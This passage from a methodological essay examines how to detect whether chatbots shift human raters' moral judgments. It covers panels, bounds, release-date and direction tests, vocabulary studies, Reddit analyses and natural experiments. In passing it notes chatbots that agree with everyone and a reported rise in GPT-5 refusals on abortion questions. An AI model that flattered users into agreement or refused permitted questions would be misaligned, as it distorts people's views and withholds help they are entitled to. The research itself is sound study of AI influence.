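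Another check is whether more exposure goes with more change, known as a dose-response relationship. In Serlin and Yorgason's Twitter study, daily users shifted most. Less frequent users shifted in the same direction, but that shift could have been due to chance. Among the original daily users, those who still used Twitter daily in 2024 had moved right, and those who had stopped had not. Serlin and Yorgason do not attribute this difference to quitting, because the people who quit were more liberal to begin with.

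A difference in moral judgments that grows from monthly to weekly to daily AI users would suggest that AI had an effect, but it wouldn't rule out a confounder. Openness, for example, could produce the same pattern if it rises steadily with AI use. A flat pattern wouldn't rule out an effect either, because a few conversations might be enough to produce most of it.

Finally, a developer can include questions that AI should not affect. Twitter users moved right on race, economic fairness and the war in Ukraine, but not on climate, where Musk, who runs an electric car company, is less conservative. They did not move on abortion or same-sex relationships either. A general drift to the right would probably have changed their answers to those questions too.

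Such questions are harder to find for chatbots, which will discuss almost anything. The best candidates may be scenarios on which chatbots and raters already gave the same mix of verdicts in the first round. Suppose heavy users gain three points relative to light users on the main questions and two points on these. Subtracting the two points from the three leaves one point that AI might explain, assuming that whatever produced the two points affected both sets of questions equally. As with dropping outdated items, the developer should choose these questions before seeing the answers.

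### Bounds

When the assumptions are doubtful, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. Suppose approval rose three points more among heavy users than among light users. The developer believes that spillover raised light users' approval by between zero and three points, and that the groups' organic changes differed by at most two points in either direction. Under these limits, the smallest possible effect is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 point, and the largest is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points. Sampling error widens the range further.

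To justify the limit on organic change, the developer can use the largest divergence between the groups over a similar period before chatbots, if it has the data. The limit on spillover is harder to justify because nothing before 2022 shows how large spillover might be. The developer could compare light users in places with different amounts of AI-written text. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* estimates that language models helped write 29.2% of consumer complaints from Arkansas in early and mid-2024, but only 2.6% of those from West Virginia. If light users' judgments shifted more where such text was common, spillover would be a plausible reason. But the states differ in many other ways, and some of the variation in the estimates may be noise. The estimates for California and New York, which had far more complaints, were nearly identical at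 17.4% and 16.6%.

If a developer assumes only that spillover pushed light users in the same direction as heavy users, and that heavy users would not have moved further than light users without AI, then the true effect is at least three points, apart from sampling error. A backlash among people who refuse AI would violate the first assumption, which is another reason to ask light users why they use AI so little.

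### Can a low-exposure panel last?

The case against relying on a panel of non-users is that it will shrink and become less typical. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who did not use chatbots fell from 67% in August 2024 to 51% in February 2026, although the wording of the question changed. At that rate, about 83% of non-users would remain non-users each year, and a panel of 500 would shrink to about 290 after three years. Raters may take up AI faster than the public because people who do paid online tasks already have more experience with it.

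A developer could detect a difference of about 2.6 points with 290 light users, 290 heavy users and 20 questions whose changes are slightly correlated. If only 50 light users remained, the smallest difference it could detect would be about 4.6 points, even with 1,000 heavy users.

The remaining members would also be unusual. Pew Research Center found that 77% of adults over 65 never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Reweighting by age would help until the panel had too few young people, but a 25-year-old who avoids chatbots in 2029 may differ from her peers in ways that reweighting can't correct. Spillover will also keep exposing abstainers to AI indirectly, so they will become less useful as an unexposed comparison group.

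Many light users seem likely to stay that way. Two-thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 5% said they were very or extremely likely to. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in the UK deliberately limit their AI use, mostly over privacy and security. People who limit their use would still be helpful, because the comparison needs raters who differ in exposure but doesn't need any who have had none.

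The panel's members do not have to hold typical opinions. They can be much stricter than other raters about broken promises, as long as their views would have changed at a similar rate without AI. This requirement is weaker, but an older and more wary group may well not meet it. A trial that randomly assigned people to avoid AI would solve this problem, but people are unlikely to agree to that for years, whereas light users may need no persuading.

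The panel might be worth having even if it revealed little about AI influence. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports case studies in which people who do not use language models had different needs from current users. A developer that hears only from enthusiastic users could overlook those needs.

On balance, a developer that can afford a low-exposure panel should start one soon, because it can't collect today's answers later. It should give the panel only human-written scenarios and report the results as bounds. The bounds will probably widen over the years as spillover grows and the groups' organic changes diverge. They should be narrowest over short periods, such as the weeks before and after a company changes a widely used chatbot, because spillover and divergence have little time to build up.

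## Using release dates and the direction of the shift

Widely used chatbots are released and updated on specific dates, and their answers to moral questions may lean a particular way. If AI is changing raters' judgments, the change should start or speed up around one of those dates. It should also be largest on the questions where the chatbot's answers differ most from people's. Ordinary moral change has no particular reason to follow either pattern, though it might by coincidence. Researchers have looked for these patterns in speech, chatbot logs and online comments, but not in raters' judgments.

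### Words that ChatGPT prefers

The most developed example concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, tested whether people had begun to talk more like ChatGPT. They transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They avoided YouTube's own transcripts because "um" suddenly became more common in them around May 2020, probably due to a change in YouTube's transcription software.

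To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, the researchers had several versions of it polish texts that people had written without it, such as scientific abstracts. They then gave each word a score:

score = ln(odds that a polished text contains the word) − ln(odds that an original text contains it)

If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the polished versions, its odds rise about 25-fold, and its score is ln(25), or 3.2. A word that becomes neither more nor less common after ChatGPT's polishing scores zero. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4, so polishing raised its odds more than 50-fold.

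The researchers also had to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. To do this, they built a synthetic control from the frequencies of about 100 unaffected words, which had scores near zero and meanings close to "delve". They weighted these frequencies to best match the use of "delve" over the four years before ChatGPT's release, then tracked the same weighted mix for 18 months afterward. If the mix rose by 5% and "delve" rose by 40%, the extra rise would be the estimated effect of the release.

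The researchers checked the result with two placebo tests. First, they repeated the analysis for each neutral word, as if ChatGPT had favored it. In the academic talks, "delve" departed from its synthetic control more than about 99% of these words did from theirs (p = 0.01). Second, they tried false release dates at three-month intervals over the two years before the actual release. The departure was largest with the true date.

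The direction of change also fits an AI effect. Use of many of the 20 words that ChatGPT favors most grew by 25–50% a year relative to their controls, and most words with a significant increase were ones ChatGPT strongly favors. However, some favored words did not spread at all.

In podcasts, "delve" became significantly more common in science and technology, business, and education, but not in religion or sport. We would expect this pattern if people in technical and professional fields encounter more AI text. But the three significant results were borderline, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, and finding a significant increase in some topics but not others does not show that the increase differed between topics.

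In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker pattern in 1,326 episodes of science and technology podcasts. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became more common overall, while words with similar meanings did not. But the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm" and "crucial" became less common. The researchers note that many of the overused words had been spreading before 2022. They also suggest that "align" may have spread because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. In that case, AI would have changed what people talked about without influencing their choice of words.

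*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar contrast between overused and ordinary words in news writing, though chatbots may have written some of that text. Conversation is better evidence of a change in people, but a speaker can start using "delve" without changing her opinions.

### Model updates and the diversity of users' messages

Qiu and colleagues describe the loop between chatbots and human feedback, and they looked for signs of it at the dates of model updates. In their formal model, one AI learns from N − 1 people, and each of them learns from the AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2. People do not realize that the AI's belief already includes their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. Each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled evidence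 by (N − 1)λ1λ2.

If this number is below 1, the recycled evidence fades and beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and one AI, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push it above 1. The model assumes a true answer, which many moral questions may not have. It also does not predict which false belief the group will adopt, because that depends on chance errors early on, so it gives a developer no direction to test.

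The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics at the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be farther apart in the tree.

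They then used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend:

diversity = starting level + b × time + k × time since the update

Time since the update is zero before the update, so b is the old slope and k is the change in slope, or kink. Most other influences on diversity, such as growth in the number of users, change gradually and should not change the slope on the day of an update. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates studied.

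Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. For the last GPT-3.5 update, there was a significant downturn in only two of six versions of the analysis. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the same individuals had changed. All six estimates pointed toward less diversity, but only two were significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

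Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage. An update changes a model's abilities as well as its opinions, so people may start using it for different tasks. Even a clear fall in diversity would be weak evidence of a change in moral judgment, because someone may stop asking a chatbot about euthanasia without changing her mind about it.

A developer could use the same design on moral ratings but would need frequent measurements. Suppose 1,000 different raters judge one scenario each week for six months before and six months after an update. The developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope of about 0.16 points a week, which adds up to more than four points by the end of the second six months. Detecting smaller effects would require more raters or an average over many scenarios.

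### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied about 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They treated everything posted from September 2022 through February 2023 as the treatment group, whether or not the author used ChatGPT, and everything posted in the same months a year earlier as the control group. They then compared the change after November 30 in the two periods, a form of difference-in-differences. They measured political slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more often, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices".

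After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning authors' comments became more liberal by 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became more conservative by about the same amount. The researchers calculate that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile.

Regression to the mean could explain at least some of the polarization. Wang and colleagues labeled authors as liberal or conservative based on their comments from June through November 2021. The control period began in September 2021, so its first half overlapped with the labeling period. Some authors were labeled liberal partly because they happened to use more Democratic phrases than usual in those months, and their later comments would tend to be closer to the center.

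Suppose comments by authors with the liberal label averaged −0.020 during the overlap and −0.017 ever after. The comparison would then give

(−0.017 − (−0.017)) − (−0.017 − (−0.020)) = −0.003.

This looks like a move to the left after ChatGPT's release, although nothing changed in 2022. The same problem would make authors labeled conservative seem to move right. It would most affect authors with few comments, because chance affects their averages more. Wang and colleagues did find most of the polarization among less active authors, but they attributed it to these authors' greater use of chatbots. Labeling authors only by their comments from before September 2021 would remove the overlap.

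The researchers tried three earlier release dates and found no similar polarization, but a false date would reveal this problem only if the labeling period ended near it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used 66 false dates in their study of how often people post. After ChatGPT's release, posts in communities devoted to idle curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities (p = 0.002). But tests with the false dates showed that the curiosity communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

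Wang and colleagues' comparison would cancel out a steady trend, which would affect both years equally, but not the effect of an event in only one of the years. The US midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the fall in hostility may partly reflect people calming down after the campaign.

Wang and colleagues say that changed text does not establish changed beliefs. They found that comments they classified as AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were answering, so a person's comments could become more extreme while her views stayed the same. The classification is also unreliable. On average, their detector gave comments a 28.6% probability of being human-written, even though three-quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT was released.

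### Testing direction in moral ratings

A developer could adapt Yakura and colleagues' word scores to moral questions as follows:

1. Choose questions that people answered before ChatGPT's release.
2. Put each question many times to the chatbots that raters use. The gap is the chatbots' approval rate minus the earlier human approval rate.
3. Ask comparable raters the same questions now. The shift is their approval rate minus the earlier human one.
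4. Fit a line through the results: shift = background shift + c × gap.

Here c is the share of the gap that raters have closed. If AI has influenced them, shifts should grow with the gap. Where the gap is zero, only the background shift should remain. This invented example includes the man who cancels on his friend:

| Is it acceptable to... | Earlier raters | Chatbots | Gap | Raters now | Shift |
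|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancel on a friend because of exhaustion? | 50% | 90% | +40 | 58% | +8 |
| keep quiet about a colleague's mistake? | 40% | 64% | +24 | 46% | +6 |
| return a dress after wearing it once? | 30% | 30% | 0 | 33% | +3 |
| tell a dying relative a comforting lie? | 70% | 54% | −16 | 71% | +1 |

These figures fit the line shift = 3 + 0.125 × gap. Approval rose by three points regardless of what the chatbots answered, perhaps because the pool got younger or the instructions changed. Raters also moved an eighth of the way toward the chatbots, which accounts for five of the eight points in the first row. On the last question, approval rose even though the chatbots are stricter than people, so the direction of the shift alone would not reveal their influence.

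Chatbot-written answers produce the same pattern. If 5% of answers come from a chatbot, measured approval moves 5% of the way toward the chatbot's approval rate on every question. This would account for two of the five points in the first row. Running the test in supervised sessions would leave only the three points that come from changed judgments.

Noise in the old data can also create a false result. If the earlier raters' approval of some act was too low by chance, both the gap and the shift will be too large. Suppose 30 people judged each question before 2022, about half of them approved, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points. Chance alone would then make it look as if raters had moved about 17% of the way toward the chatbots. To avoid this, the developer can split the earlier raters at random and use one half to calculate the gaps and the other to calculate the shifts.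 Any remaining noise in the gaps will then make c too small.

Four questions would be too few for a real test, because opinions on different moral questions change at different rates even without AI. In the public survey data that Strimling and colleagues studied, opinions typically shifted by 4.8 points over four years. If background shifts vary by that much and gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the developer would need about 30 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a c of 0.125, and about 180 for a c of 0.05.

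Synthetic controls are harder to adapt. The developer could combine questions with no gap so that together they match the past trend of a question with a large gap, but usually only long-running public surveys have enough measurements from before 2022 to do this.

### How models' moral answers differ from people's

Studies of current models suggest that many gaps between model and human judgments are large enough to test. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared models with Reddit users on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The closest individual models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points in how often they judged the behavior "acceptable". On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the difference for GPT models was about 34 points, and models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Chatbots would therefore tend to make raters more lenient on contested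 questions. But the human verdicts date from 2024, so chatbots may have already influenced them.

Kirgis compared models' moral judgments with human ratings from the 2015 Moral Foundations Vignettes, which predate chatbots. On average, models judged cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty more harshly than people did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disrespect for authority and acts that people find degrading. The largest difference was on loyalty. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. If models are influencing raters, raters should have become more tolerant of this employee and less tolerant of a student who copies a classmate's exam answers.

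The direction also varies between models. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while models from xAI and Meta were closer to the human ratings overall. A developer should therefore weight each model's answers by how much the raters use that model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that larger models tend to agree with the average human preferences in the Moral Machine study of self-driving cars, but they express those preferences almost without exception, while people are divided. Influence from such models would turn modest majorities among raters into larger ones. The survey also reports that models match human judgments better in some languages than in others. A developer with raters in several countries could check whether raters shift most in the languages where model and human judgments differ most.

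### When society was already moving that way

Chatbots may lean in the direction that opinion was already moving. Strimling and colleagues theorize that moral opinions spread through arguments about certain values, and models emphasized those same values in Kirgis's study. If the theory is right, organic change could produce larger shifts on questions with larger gaps even if no rater had ever used a chatbot.

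Anderson and colleagues raise the same possibility about vocabulary. Models may have learned to overuse words that were already becoming popular and then made them spread faster. In that case, AI would have caused part of the rise, but a researcher who looked only at the direction of the shift would attribute all of it to AI.

A developer can check the result by running the same test on an earlier period. Suppose opinion moved 10% of the way toward today's chatbots between 2018 and 2022, before anyone could have used them, and 12.5% of the way between 2022 and 2026. Only the extra 2.5% would be a sign of AI influence. For the man who cancels on his friend, that is a shift of one point instead of five. This assumes that the earlier movement would have continued at the same rate.

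The developer can also look at questions where chatbots' answers run against the earlier trend. If approval of some act was rising before 2022 but has since started to fall, and chatbots' answers are critical of the act, organic change is a less plausible explanation. A political backlash could still produce the same reversal.

### When influence doesn't follow the model's verdicts

The direction test assumes that chatbots move people toward the chatbots' own answers. But in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots that gave no recommendation still shifted people's priorities toward independence and personal success. A chatbot might do this through the considerations it raises. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, autonomy made up 22.3% of the values in models' explanations but 5.5% of those in people's.

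Factual summaries can have a similar effect. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which summaries of historical events influenced people's opinions, although nobody had designed them to persuade. *GPT-4o Summaries of Historical Events Pushed Readers Toward More Liberal Conclusions* (2026) reports that the experiment had 1,912 participants, and that those who read AI summaries of two events in labor and civil rights history expressed more liberal views than those who read Wikipedia's. A developer that collected only the model's moral verdicts would not measure this influence.

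The test would also miss the effect of a chatbot that agrees with everyone, because lenient raters might become more lenient and strict ones stricter, leaving the average unchanged. To detect this, the developer would need to record how strongly raters approve or disapprove and check whether their answers have spread apart.

People may also react against AI. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in medical abstracts between 2024 and early 2025, possibly because writers had come to associate it with chatbots. Raters who reacted the same way to a moral view they associated with AI would move away from the model's answers.

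A developer could measure each chatbot's influence directly instead of relying on verdicts. It would randomly assign some people to discuss a scenario with the chatbot and others to think about it alone, then use the difference between the two groups' judgments in place of the gap. This experiment costs more than collecting the chatbot's answers, and it measures the effect of only one conversation.

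### Archiving models' answers

Any test of direction needs answers from the models that raters used at the time, because current models may answer differently. In Yakura and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 raised the odds of "delve" appearing in a scientific abstract more than 300-fold, GPT-4-turbo about 100-fold, and GPT-4o about 40-fold. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o would greatly underestimate how much the earlier models raised those odds.

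Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that if nobody asked a chatbot a question at the time, researchers cannot find out later how it would have answered. Keeping a copy of the model would help, but a chatbot's answers also depend on the company's hidden instructions, safety filters and stored information about each user. Their project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, its measurements suggested that GPT-5 had begun refusing more questions about abortion, then returned to normal a week later.

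A developer could build a similar archive for its moral scenarios. Each week, it would ask the chatbots its raters use most about every scenario several times, in the raters' languages, and save the full answers. It should use the consumer versions where possible, since a version for programmers may have different instructions.

With such an archive, the developer could test timing and direction together. Suppose an update changes a chatbot's verdict on 20 scenarios but not on 200 others. If raters' judgments then moved toward the new verdicts on the 20 but stayed the same on the 200, rater turnover or new instructions would be unlikely to explain the shift, because both would usually affect all the scenarios. This is probably the most convincing test available without an experiment.

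Release dates and the direction of the shift could still mislead if one event influenced both the company and the public. Metaxa and Engler note that GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication. If raters' views on abortion had changed that month, the debate could have caused the change. Archived answers would help because the developer could exclude scenarios related to major news events.

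### Bans, outages and staggered launches

When an outside event changes people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to their moral views, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) and *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study productivity, and *Beyond Code* found an immediate fall of 8.7% among software developers in Italy. Some Italians may have evaded the ban with virtual private networks, which would make its measured effect too small. The ban also lasted only about four weeks, so it would have been a poor test of whether long-term use changes moral judgments.

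In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used this change to study web searches, because households already using ChatGPT without an account could not choose when they got the feature. If a new chatbot's launch is staggered, a developer could compare raters in countries that receive it early with raters in countries that receive it late, provided moral opinion had been changing at similar rates in both before the launch.

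None of these studies measured moral judgments. Haslberger ran an experiment in the UK on people's views on AI and how governments should regulate it. The closest natural experiment on attitudes is Serlin and Yorgason's study of Twitter after its sale, which did not involve chatbots.

Outages are much more frequent than bans. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) used unexpected ChatGPT outages to study small investors. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examined how Reddit users reacted to a ChatGPT outage in December 2024.

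Chatbot outages are better suited to detecting chatbot-written answers than to detecting lasting changes in moral views. An outage of a few hours stops raters from consulting that chatbot but is unlikely to reverse a lasting change in their views. If copying normally raises measured approval from 50% to 52%, as in the first example of chatbot-written answers, approval should fall back to 50% during an outage. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a developer would need about 10,000 independent judgments made during outages and as many from other times. The difference would be smaller if some raters switched to another chatbot.

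Randomly assigning people to give up AI is more informative about lasting changes than waiting for an outage. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a two-week experiment of this kind with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The experiment measured loneliness and social contact, but a similar one could easily include moral scenarios.
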